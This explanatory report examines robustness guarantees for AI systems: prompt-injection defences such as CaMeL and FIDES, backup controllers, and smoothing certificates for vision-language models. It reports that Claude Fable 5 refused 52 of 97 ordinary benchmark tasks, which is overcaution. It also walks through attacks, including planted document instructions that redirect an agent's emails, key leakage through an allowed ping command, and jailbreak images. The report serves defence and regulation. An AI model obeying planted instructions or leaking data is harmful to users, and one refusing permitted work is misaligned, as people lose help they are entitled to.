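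Finally, the standard has to specify when a result expires. Owotogbe and colleagues call for new assessments at planned intervals and after important changes, including retraining, a failure in use, or the discovery of a new type of attack. An update should trigger a new assessment because, as FAR.AI's tests show, it can remove one weakness and leave others in place. The expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5, but found a comparable or greater number for the newer model in the other four areas.

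Several practitioners warned against repeating the full audit after every change, and some wanted lighter demands on low-risk systems. A standard could require a short automated test after each update, with a full red-team exercise only after major changes or at fixed intervals. With invented figures, the main entries for a narrow product and an assistant might look like this:

| | Road-sign reader in a car | General-purpose assistant |
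|---|---|---|
| Claim | Testers cannot make it misread more than 1% of stop signs | No single method gets usable answers to more than 75% of a set of weapons-related requests |
| Scope | Stickers and paint on up to a tenth of the sign, in any weather | Text, images, speech and web pages, with all filters on |
| Attacker effort | Two experts with the weights, for 200 hours | Ten experts with details of the defences, for 1,000 hours in total, plus adaptive automated attacks |
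| Version | Model weights, camera and software release | Model, filters, built-in instructions and reasoning setting |
| Retest | When the weights or camera change, or a new physical attack appears | After a major update or a newly published jailbreak, and at least every six months |

The road-sign entries could stay in force for years if the manufacturer rarely changed the model. The assistant's testing hours would need regular review, because better attack tools could let future testers do in a day what now takes a month.

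## The case for guarantees about the system around the model

An assistant that misreads an email does limited damage if the software around it will not send, delete or pay for anything as a result. A regulator could therefore accept that the model will sometimes fail and require guarantees about that software instead. Most designs that take this approach are for agents, which are assistants that can use tools such as email, files and a web browser. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and use software outside the model to check its every action. Attackers keep breaking defences that rely on the model, so the security argument should hold whichever model the system uses.

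### Separating instructions from data

Prompt injections, the instructions that attackers plant in material a model reads, can work because the model receives them in the same stream of text as the user's request. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps the two apart. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its parts:

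- The privileged model sees only trusted information, namely the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that sets out the steps of the task.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted material, such as documents and web pages, and returns text or other values. It cannot use tools.
- The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each value came from and checks a security policy before each use of a tool.

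In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed the design after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". He had proposed the split between two models in 2023.

### A document with a planted instruction

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a summary of a budget document to Dana, a colleague. A contractor who can edit the document has added a line telling the assistant to send the company's salary file to an outside address. An ordinary assistant reads the document and then decides what to do next, so the line can affect its decision. With CaMeL, the privileged model writes the program before any part of the system opens the document:

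1. Read the budget document.
2. Have the quarantined model summarise it.
3. Email the summary to Dana's address.

No step opens the salary file or sends a second email. The planted line reaches only the quarantined model, which may follow it but can only return text. That text becomes the body of Dana's email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar example in which the attacker can still change the email's contents at will. Dana might receive a false budget figure or a request to approve a fake invoice.

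Now suppose the user wants the summary sent to "the project lead named in the document". The quarantined model has to extract the address, and the contractor can substitute another one. Every step still runs as planned, but the email goes to the attacker unless a policy on the data prevents it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic policies for FIDES, a related design from Microsoft. The first allows a consequential action only if it depends entirely on trusted data. This would block the email, because its address came from an untrusted document. The second allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it. If Ana, Ben and Dana may read the budget document, and Ben, Dana and Eve may read a related email, then only Ben and Dana may receive a summary of both. This policy would also block the email to the attacker, who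 is not a permitted reader.

### Guarantees about actions and guarantees about outputs

CaMeL's central guarantee is control-flow integrity. As Peters-Gill and colleagues define it, trusted information fixes a plan that sets which tools the system uses, and in what order, for each possible set of intermediate results. Untrusted data can select a branch of the plan but cannot add one. If a policy is in force, the system also refuses any planned action that would use data from a forbidden source or send data to a forbidden recipient.

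Control-flow integrity limits the system's actions for any untrusted input, so unlike a robustness certificate, it needs no norm or radius. But it does not guarantee that anything the model reports is true.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters for images. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The privileged model cannot see the screen, so it writes a branch for each situation it expects, such as a cookie notice that needs closing. A quarantined vision model reports which situation applies. An attacker who fools the vision model can choose the branch, which the paper calls branch steering. In one test, altered pixels in an advertisement made the vision model return the wrong place to click, and a second model that checked its answers did not catch the error. The altered advertisement is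 an ordinary adversarial example, so an agent protected by CaMeL would still benefit from a more robust vision model.

Limits on actions also do little when the output itself causes the harm. An assistant can cause harm without using any tool by giving a user instructions for making a weapon. A classifier that labels medical scans for a doctor has no separate action to block. System guarantees therefore work better for assistants that use tools, for which robustness certificates are hardest to define, than for many narrow classifiers.

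Finally, a guarantee that the system enforces a policy protects only against what the policy forbids. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains. The flaw was that its list of permitted commands included `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and leak them through the address lookup that `ping` triggers.

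### Tasks completed with and without protection

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the drawbacks of fixing the plan in advance. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, banking, travel and workplace messaging, so that several agents share each task. Each agent ran CaMeL with no data policies.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
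|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The success rates of the two strongest models fell by about 15 percentage points or less, while the other three models completed about half as many tasks as before. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the tasks even without an attack, perhaps because they resembled a security test. On the other 45, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

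GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, so the benchmark shows no security benefit from CaMeL for that model. But the attacks came from a fixed set, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks might succeed. For the newest models, the case for CaMeL rests more on its guarantee than on these measurements.

Data policies reduce task completion further. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that enabling CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes. In Costa and colleagues' tests with an older model, GPT-4o, an ordinary agent completed 98.8% of banking tasks and 93.3% of messaging tasks. Policy checks cut these figures to 37.5% and 20%. FIDES hides untrusted data from the planning model so that fewer later actions break the rules. It completed 52.5% and 47.6% under similar checks. The checks stopped every attack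 that broke the policies, whereas 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent.

Some of these losses are unavoidable, because the user wants the agent to do what the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions. Costa and colleagues found that 44% of banking tasks, but only 5% of office tasks, require steps that depend on what the agent reads. FIDES can recover some of the losses by limiting how much the planning model learns. For example, when the planning model needs to know whether an email requests a meeting, the quarantined model can answer only yes or no. That answer is too short to carry an instruction, although the sender can still lie about the meeting.

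Agents that work from screenshots lose more performance because their plans must anticipate many more situations. Foerster and colleagues' plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 for AgentDojo. Their design kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when one success in five attempts was enough, but only 28% with a single attempt.

Protection also takes time. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL took an average of 165 seconds per task with one model and 105 with another. The paper's own defence, which tests whether untrusted text caused each action, took 32 to 41 seconds.

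### Keeping the guarantee intact

A system of agents can be insecure even when each agent is protected. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague. The summary contained an instruction planted in the database, and the coordinating agent put it into a message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and followed the planted instruction, emailing the applicants' details to an outsider.

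The proposed remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the record of where each value came from. It stopped all the attacks in the benchmark, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%. A mandate that certified each agent separately would miss failures in how agents pass information to each other.

The interpreter can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can fail to track a secret when a program skips a step. Suppose a program sets a marker to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the secret account balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs and the marker keeps its public label. A later step can then send an email whenever the marker is "rich", which reveals that the balance is high.

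Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, with a machine-checked proof that rules out such leaks. If an observer cannot tell two inputs apart, the results they see must have the same probabilities, except that the program may finish in one case and not the other. An agent written in the language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The proof covers only flows of information under the chosen labels, and programmers can make explicit exceptions, so it does not guarantee a perfect benchmark score.

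Other designs simplify what the interpreter tracks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's use of Python because its flexible features make strong guarantees difficult. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) replaces Python with a small planning language and adds a database of the user's permissions and a log of disclosures. *Kaer* (2026) handles plans that fail partway through. Agents can describe the failure only in a fixed vocabulary, and the system accepts a repaired plan only if it satisfies the original policies or the user explicitly authorises it.

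### Writing policies and asking for approval

Somebody has to write the policy. A phone app's developer can list its permissions once because the app does a fixed set of things, but an assistant may get a different task with every request. An interpreter cannot enforce "do not share sensitive data" until someone specifies which data are sensitive and who may receive them. A language model could translate the user's wishes into formal rules, but then the guarantee would again depend on an untrusted model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats checking such translations as an open research problem. Until researchers solve it, a mandate would be easier to apply to a company assistant with a short list of duties than to one that accepts any request.

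When a policy blocks a step, the system can ask the user to approve it, but too many requests weaken this safeguard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear how it would affect the user's files.

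Better design can reduce the number of approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Code made 84% fewer requests when it could run commands freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that plans ahead to avoid steps that need approval. A standard should therefore count approvals alongside completed tasks. Otherwise, a product could pass by leaving every hard decision to its user.

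### Backup controllers

Engineers have long used a similar approach for machines whose controllers they cannot fully verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex primary controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. If a monitor detects that the machine is about to breach a safety limit, it hands control to a simpler backup that engineers have verified.

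The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent the accident. For example, a hypothetical car travelling at 20 metres a second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must start braking once the distance is 42 metres or less. At greater distances the neural network can steer freely, and nobody has to prove anything about it, provided it does not increase the car's speed.

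Later versions of the Simplex architecture relax some of its requirements. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the advance proof of the backup with checks during operation. In their simulated case study, neural networks provably avoided collisions between F-16 aircraft even though they occasionally issued unsafe commands. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, let the primary controller resume control once the danger has passed and retrain it to behave more safely. They applied the method to a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such backups as a practical complement to verification where engineers cannot verify the whole learned system.

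A backup controller needs a safe action to fall back on. An assistant can usually refuse to act, but a car on a motorway cannot. The monitor also needs reliable information. An attacker who fools the camera may not affect a monitor that measures distance with radar, but a monitor that relies on the same vision model as the car's main controller can fail along with it. To catch a misread speed-limit sign, the monitor would need another source for the correct limit, such as a map.

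## Whether certificates cover attacks on multimodal systems

An agent whose software limits its actions can still take the wrong one if its vision model misreads an altered picture. A certificate for the vision model could reduce that risk, and researchers have begun to extend certificates to models that combine images, text and readings from several sensors. Most of these certificates cover small changes to an image, but many attacks on assistants do not work by slightly changing a correct input.

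### Sorting free-text answers into classes

Randomized smoothing relies on counting matching answers, and free-text replies rarely match. If every distinct sentence counted as its own class, almost every class would get only one vote.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues, in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, add a second model, here called the judge, which sorts the answers. They describe three versions:

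- For content moderation, the judge labels each answer harmful or harmless, and the certifier counts the labels.
- For a robot with a fixed list of commands, such as "gripper-open" or "base-stop", the commands are the classes. The judge only corrects typing errors.
- For general questions, the judge compares each new answer with the earlier ones and adds a vote to any that means the same. The system returns the answer with the most votes.

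In each version, the certifier adds noise to the image, keeps the text fixed, and applies the usual smoothing formula to the share of votes for the most common output. The robot is the easiest case because its model, whatever its size, already behaves like a classifier.

The moderation version produces a label rather than a reply, which Seferis and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If 90% of the answers to noisy copies are harmless, the certified label is "harmless", but a product that showed the user one answer at random would show a harmful one 10% of the time. To avoid this, the product would have to pick a reply that the judge had labelled harmless.

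### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose a share p of the answers is really harmless, and the judge gets a share ε of its labels wrong. It then labels as harmless a share q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε. Solving for p gives the correction that Seferis and colleagues use:

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With q = 0.90 and ε = 0.05, p is about 0.94. The correction raises the estimate because, when most answers are harmless, the judge mislabels more harmless answers than harmful ones. Seferis and colleagues also prove that a certifier can skip the correction when q is above one half and ε is below one half, because q is then a safe lower limit for p.

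Both results assume only two kinds of answer and a judge that errs equally often in each direction. The correction also needs the judge's actual error rate, although Seferis and colleagues describe ε as a bound on it. Suppose q is 0.80 and the judge errs 1% of the time. Then p is 0.81, which gives a radius of 0.43 at a noise level of σ = 0.5. A developer who cautiously assumed an error rate of 10% would get p = 0.875 and a radius of 0.58, which is a third too large. A regulator should therefore ask for the uncorrected figure.

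A judge is also unlikely to make errors equally often in both directions. FAR.AI's automated graders missed 23.6% of jailbreaks but wrongly flagged only 2.3% of other responses. A judge with those error rates would label half of the answers harmless when only 36% were. The certifier could issue a "harmless" certificate for a model that gave harmful answers to most of the noisy copies. Raising the pass mark from 50% of the votes to 61% would fix this, provided the judge's error rates stayed the same on new answers.

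Within the certified radius, the judge's majority verdict cannot change, however inaccurate the judge is. The assumptions are needed only for the further claim that the verdict is correct.

### The test on LLaVA 1.6

Seferis and colleagues tried the moderation version on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with the language model Gemma 2 as the judge. They took their picture and prompts from an earlier study in which researchers altered a picture until a model complied with requests it normally refused. These included requests for a tweet arguing that COVID-19 is a hoax and for instructions for robbing a bank. The picture did not have to be related to the request.

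With σ = 0.5, the radius with 100 noisy copies was about half that with 10,000 copies and about 60% of that with 1,000. Certified accuracy was about 15% lower with 100 copies than with 10,000. On four data-centre graphics processors, certification took about 1.6 seconds for up to 50 copies, 2.8 seconds for 100 and 38 seconds for 1,000.

Seferis and colleagues plotted results for four prompts. One could not be certified because the model gave mostly harmful answers to its noisy copies. Smoothing can protect a refusal only if the model refuses most of the noisy copies.

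The certificate also covers only small changes to that picture, with that prompt. A user who wants to jailbreak an assistant can upload a different picture or reword the request. Seferis and colleagues leave changes to characters and words for future work, and note that text has no obvious equivalent of Gaussian noise.

### From radii to grey levels

A radius is easier to judge when expressed as a change to the image. A 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,528 values. If every value changes by the same amount, the l2 length of the change is about 388 times that amount, because 388 is roughly the square root of 150,528. A radius of 1.6, the largest that 10,000 unanimous votes can certify at σ = 0.5, therefore allows a change of about 0.0041 per value on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about one grey level out of 255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

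| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | l2 length |
|---|---|
| Every value by 1 grey level | 1.5 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1.7 |
| Every value by 8 grey levels | 12 |
| A sticker on 1% of the image, changing each value there by half the scale | 19 |
| Every value by 16 grey levels | 24 |

Only the first of these changes lies within a radius of 1.6. The third, which is the usual limit for attacks that people do not notice, is almost eight times that radius. The gap grows with image size. In an image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, the same radius covers a change of only about a quarter of a grey level per value.

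Cullen and colleagues prove a general rule for converting between norms. If an input has d values and a certificate covers changes up to r in the lp norm, then it covers an attacker who works in the lq norm only up to

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r

For an l2 certificate and an l-infinity attacker, p is 2 and 1/q is 0, so the limit is r/√d. In the hand-worked example with two inputs, this gives 1.6/√2, or 1.13, just below the exact answer of 1.14. For the photograph, it gives 1.6/388, which is the single grey level.

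Converting an l-infinity certificate to l2 also loses coverage. A certificate of 8/255 guarantees an l2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03, because an attacker can leave the certified region by changing a single pixel value by 9 grey levels, a change nobody would see.

The rule only marks where the guarantee stops, so the model may resist much larger changes. But an attacker can choose the norm, so a mandate should name the changes a model must resist and require a certificate that covers them directly. This is hard with smoothing. Nirala, Joshi and colleagues note in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* that smoothing certificates for norms other than l2 shrink as the number of input values grows, and they consider these certificates too small to be useful.

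### Certifying the image encoder

A developer can certify the encoder that turns the image into numbers for the rest of the model, instead of certifying the answer. In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) average the encoder's output over noisy copies of the image. They guarantee a minimum cosine similarity between the averaged output for an attacked image and the original output. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

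The guarantee depends on a score S, which measures how well the encoder's output survives random noise and runs from 0 to 1. For an attack of length e, the similarity is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − e/σ) − 1

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With S = 0.95 and σ = 0.5, an attack of length 0.25 leaves a similarity of at least 0.75, and one of length 0.5 leaves at least 0.48.

Ordinary encoders score poorly under noise, so Xia and colleagues add two small trained modules, one that removes noise from the image and one that repairs the encoder's output. With these modules, the average radius within which similarity stays above 0.5 rose from 0.10 to 0.46 for CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions.

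A similarity guarantee guarantees the final answer only if the next step is simple enough to analyse, such as choosing the closest of several labels. On photographs from 50 classes, the best encoder reached a certified accuracy of 81% at a radius of 0.5, about the same as ordinary smoothing. Matching photographs with captions was much harder. The same encoder ranked a correct caption first for 68% of unaltered images, but at a radius of 0.25 its certified accuracy was at most 29%, depending on the noise level. Many captions are similar, so a small shift can put a wrong one first.

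An assistant passes the encoder's output to a language model, and no formula links a similarity of 0.5 to the text that comes out. Xia and colleagues say certifying the whole model is difficult and takes a lot of computation, so they tested it with attacks instead. In one test of image captions, an attack of up to 16 grey levels reduced LLaVA 1.5's accuracy from 92% to 1%. The smoothed encoder raised accuracy under attack to 63%. The attack was roughly 50 times larger than the radii certified for the encoders, so the certificate doesn't explain the improvement, and a stronger attack might undo it.

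### When the words change

In many vision-language models, the text helps define the classifier. CLIP gives an image the label whose text is closest to it, and users can type in any labels. When a user adds a label, the old certificate no longer applies. Nirala and colleagues stored the encoder's outputs for noisy copies of the image and compared them with the new labels, which made recertification 46 times faster for one version of CLIP. The new certificate still covers only changes to the image.

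That limit matters for medical models. Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, adapt both the prompts and the image side of such models to keep them accurate under noise, and report higher certified accuracy. But *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) found that harmless changes to the question, such as reversing the order of the multiple-choice answers, could shift medical models' scores by up to 20 percentage points. A certificate for the scan would not cover these changes. A hospital product avoids the problem if it uses one fixed question instead of letting doctors type their own.

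Text can also describe the change that a certificate covers. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, consider changes of shape, style or background, for which no pixel norm makes sense. They take two descriptions, such as "a photo of gyoza" (a Japanese dumpling) and "a photo of triangular gyoza", and find the direction from one to the other in CLIP's internal space. They rotate the image's position in that direction through an angle φ. The difference between two labels' scores has the form A cos φ + B sin φ + C, so they can calculate the exact angle at which the label changes. One image's label stayed "gyoza" for 77% of the way and then changed to "samosa".

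This certificate covers a single path through the model's internal space. A real photograph of triangular gyoza may not lie on the path, and an attacker has no reason to stay on it. Yang and colleagues extend the guarantee to points within a chosen distance of the path, but they did not measure how large that distance should be for real images. They also compared their paths with sequences of real photographs. For aircraft seen from different angles, the share of the range that left the model's answer unchanged differed between the two by an average of 27 percentage points. The method is better suited to finding weaknesses in a model than to certifying it against an attacker.

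### Changing the image and the text together

Separate certificates for a post's image and text do not guarantee robustness against an attacker who can change both. Suppose a filter flags posts that score above zero, and a post scores 10. If changing the image alone or the text alone can lower the score by at most 6, the post stays flagged under either attack. Changing both can lower the score to −2, so the filter no longer flags the post.

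Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certify an image and its accompanying text together. They add noise to the image and randomly replace tokens, the words or word fragments that the model reads. They then rank all possible noisy versions by the ratio of their probability without the attack to their probability with it. In the worst case, all the "unsafe" votes come from the versions with the highest ratios. Each ratio is the product of one ratio for the image and one for the text, so a single cut-off on the product gives the worst case for both together.

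The method was tested on LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels a combination of image and text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The test used 400 memes from a collection of hateful memes, selected because the picture and the caption each looked safe but the combination did not. The attacker could change the image and append tokens to the text.

| Method | Average image radius | Average number of appended tokens |
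|---|---|---|
| Image smoothing only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text smoothing only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint certificate | 3.76, with one token appended | 3.07 |

These averages cover only the 100 memes for which at least one method could certify something. With five or more appended tokens, the joint method certified almost nothing.

The image radii look much larger than those for LLaVA 1.6, but the voting rule is different. Delattre and colleagues count a post as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy versions get that label. Four "unsafe" votes out of 10,000 are enough to establish this with 99% confidence. An image with half of its votes for "unsafe" has a radius of zero under a majority vote, but 3.9 times σ under this rule. The low threshold makes it harder for an attacker to get an unsafe post labeled safe, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If a mandate specified a radius but not the voting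 rule, developers would have an incentive to lower the threshold.

When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average fell to 1.02 tokens for text smoothing and 0.33 for the joint certificate. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two tokens is often enough to turn an unsafe prompt into a safe one. In those cases the label should change, so a better certifier could not remove the limit.

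Another method for handling appended text, erase-and-check by Kumar and colleagues, deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. If an attacker has appended up to 20 tokens to a harmful request, one of the 21 versions is the original request, so the system catches it whenever the filter would have caught the original. The guarantee needs no noise, but each harmless prompt also gets 21 chances to set off a false alarm. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of versions grows quickly, and checking a 100-token prompt for up to three inserted tokens requires filtering 166,751 versions.

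### Patches and moving vehicles

The natural way to limit a sticker or patch attack is by its area. Delattre and colleagues describe MMCert, which sets a limit on how many elements of each input the attacker can alter. It classifies random samples of the elements and combines the results.

A certifier can do better if the patch is in one piece. Suppose it classifies a 224 × 224 image 224 times, each time using only a vertical strip 20 pixels wide that starts at a different column. A square patch 22 pixels wide covers about 1% of the image and touches at most 41 of these strips. Even if the attacker controls all 41 votes, the answer cannot change when the leading class is ahead by more than 82 votes, whatever colours the patch contains. However, the classifier has to recognise the object from narrow strips. The guarantee also covers only one patch of limited size, so several stickers spread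 across a road sign would need a different calculation.

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies driving systems that combine a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The certificate guarantees that the system still detects the vehicle in front when that vehicle turns through any angle, or moves to any distance, within a stated range. These movements change so many pixels that an ordinary l2 certificate could not cover them.

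Huang and colleagues therefore divide the range into small steps. They add noise to both sensors and use the median detection confidence. Between two steps, they measure how far each sensor's data can move in units of that sensor's noise, then combine the two distances by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If the camera data can move 0.6 units and the lidar data 0.8, the combined distance is 1, and the certifier must use the 16th percentile of confidence at each step instead of the median. If that percentile is at least 0.8 at every step, the vehicle stays detected everywhere between the steps.

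In a driving simulator, certified detection under rotation reached 100%, while the certified score for locating the vehicle accurately reached 53%. The method assumes that nothing unexpected happens within a step, which Huang and colleagues checked by experiment. It also assumes that both sensors see the same moving vehicle, so it doesn't cover an attacker who fakes lidar signals. The method could still give a carmaker useful evidence, because vehicles turn and brake far more often than anyone attacks a sensor.

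### Attacks with no agreed distance

For many attacks on assistants, nobody has proposed a convincing way to measure an attack's size. Certificates exist for replacing individual words with synonyms, but a limit on the number of changed words would exclude a rephrased request that keeps its meaning with every word changed, and would allow an added "not" that can reverse the meaning.

Text placed in an image raises a similar problem. Adding white letters that cover 1% of a black 224 × 224 image changes it by an l2 distance of about 39. A certificate with that radius would also cover changing every pixel value by 25 grey levels. Some changes of that size would replace one readable instruction with another, and the model can't be required to give the same answer to both.

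When an attack is spread over a long conversation, each message may be harmless on its own, and there is no original conversation to compare it with. A planted document also has no original, because the attacker writes the whole text. Software that separates instructions from data can limit what an agent does after reading such a document, but a certificate for the model would have to define which documents count as close to each other.

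| Attack | Possible measure of size | What certificates cover |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise on an image | Length of the change | A label or a judge's verdict, for changes of about one grey level per value |
| Noise on an image and text appended to the prompt | Length and number of tokens | A safe or unsafe label, with about three appended tokens |
| Patch | Area | A label, for one small patch |
| Turning or braking vehicle | Angle or distance | Detection by camera and lidar, in simulation |
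| Change of shape or style | Position between two descriptions | A label along one path in the model's internal space |
| Rephrased request | None agreed | Swaps of single words at most |
| Text placed in an image | None agreed | Nothing |
| Long conversation | None agreed | Nothing |
| Planted document | None agreed | Nothing in the model itself |

The table omits sound because the certificates described here were tested on images, text, lidar and tabular data. A recording is a list of numbers, so smoothing could in principle cover faint noise added to it. Jain and colleagues describe inaudible commands hidden in ordinary audio, which would be a natural test case. They also report that harmful requests get past safeguards more often when spoken in different languages and accents. A change of accent is no easier to measure than a rephrasing.

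Xia and colleagues judge that certifying a whole multimodal model is expensive and difficult. This seems right for assistants that answer in free text, but too pessimistic for some products built on such models. Seferis and colleagues certified the whole path from a picture to a judge's verdict, and Delattre and colleagues certified the path from a picture and a text to a safety label. Both results depend on reducing the output to a short list of possible answers and limiting what the attacker may change. A manufacturer that uses a large model for one narrow job can often do both.

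### Where small changes matter

Small changes are a realistic threat when the attacker needs the picture to remain recognisable. Someone who posts a hateful meme wants people to understand it, so they cannot get past the filter by replacing it with an unrelated image. Someone who alters a medical scan to support a false insurance claim has a similar constraint. In both cases there is an original input, and it makes sense to require that faint noise not change its label.

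Subtle changes to images also matter when someone other than the user supplies part of the input. For example, an advertiser might control one picture on a web page that an agent reads, and want to alter it without the page's owner or visitors noticing. Jain and colleagues describe altered images that made models use tools, such as a calendar, without the user asking. In another study they cite, a single image could jailbreak a large population of agents that shared the same weaknesses.

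The certified changes are small compared with those in published attacks, which often alter every pixel value by 8 or 16 grey levels. A regulator would have to combine a certificate for one grey level with tests against these larger changes. For an assistant, the regulator could require both for the filter that screens images and text, without requiring a certificate for the assistant's replies. The developer should state the result in grey levels and appended tokens, along with the image size and the voting rule, so that a buyer can compare it with known attacks.

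## How much accuracy certification costs

A certified image classifier usually makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures than an uncertified one. Researchers measure the loss mainly on two public collections, ImageNet (photographs of 1,000 kinds of object) and CIFAR-10 (small pictures of ten kinds). BEiT, an uncertified classifier that *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses as its starting point, labels 88.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), the strongest certification methods for l2 changes are Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing, and they differ greatly in how much they reduce accuracy.

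### Lipschitz networks

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced LiResNet, the first network to provide fast deterministic certificates on ImageNet. The current leader is LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues built from orthogonal layers. Its largest version has 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

| Model | Parameters | Clean and certified accuracy, radius 36/255 | Clean and certified accuracy, radius 1 |
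|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3%, 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3%, 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues trained separate models for the two radii, so no single LipNeXt model has both 57.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1. At the smaller radius, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a percentage point higher than the best BRONet's, with over 20 times as many parameters. However, that BRONet was also trained on extra images from an image generator, while LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet.

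Both radii are small. In a 224 × 224 colour photograph, a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, allows every value to change by less than a tenth of a grey level. A radius of 1 allows every value to change by about two-thirds of a grey level.

The accuracy loss is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where a good uncertified classifier gets about 98% of pictures right and LipNeXt, trained with generated images, reaches 92.7% clean accuracy. LipNeXt certifies 81.7% of pictures at a radius of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. In 2021, a leading Lipschitz network had 74.6% clean accuracy and certified 61.4% and 32.1% at the same radii.

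### Smoothing with a denoiser

Randomized smoothing used to require a classifier trained on noisy images. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) avoided this by removing the noise from each noisy copy of an image before classifying it. They used a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise in many steps, but ran it for only one step because with more steps it tended to add false details that caused classification errors. The diffusion model and the classifier were both already publicly available, and neither needed retraining.

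This combination certified 71.1% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. At a radius of 1 it certified 54.3%. Much of the improvement came from better ordinary models, so smoothing can benefit from progress unrelated to certification.

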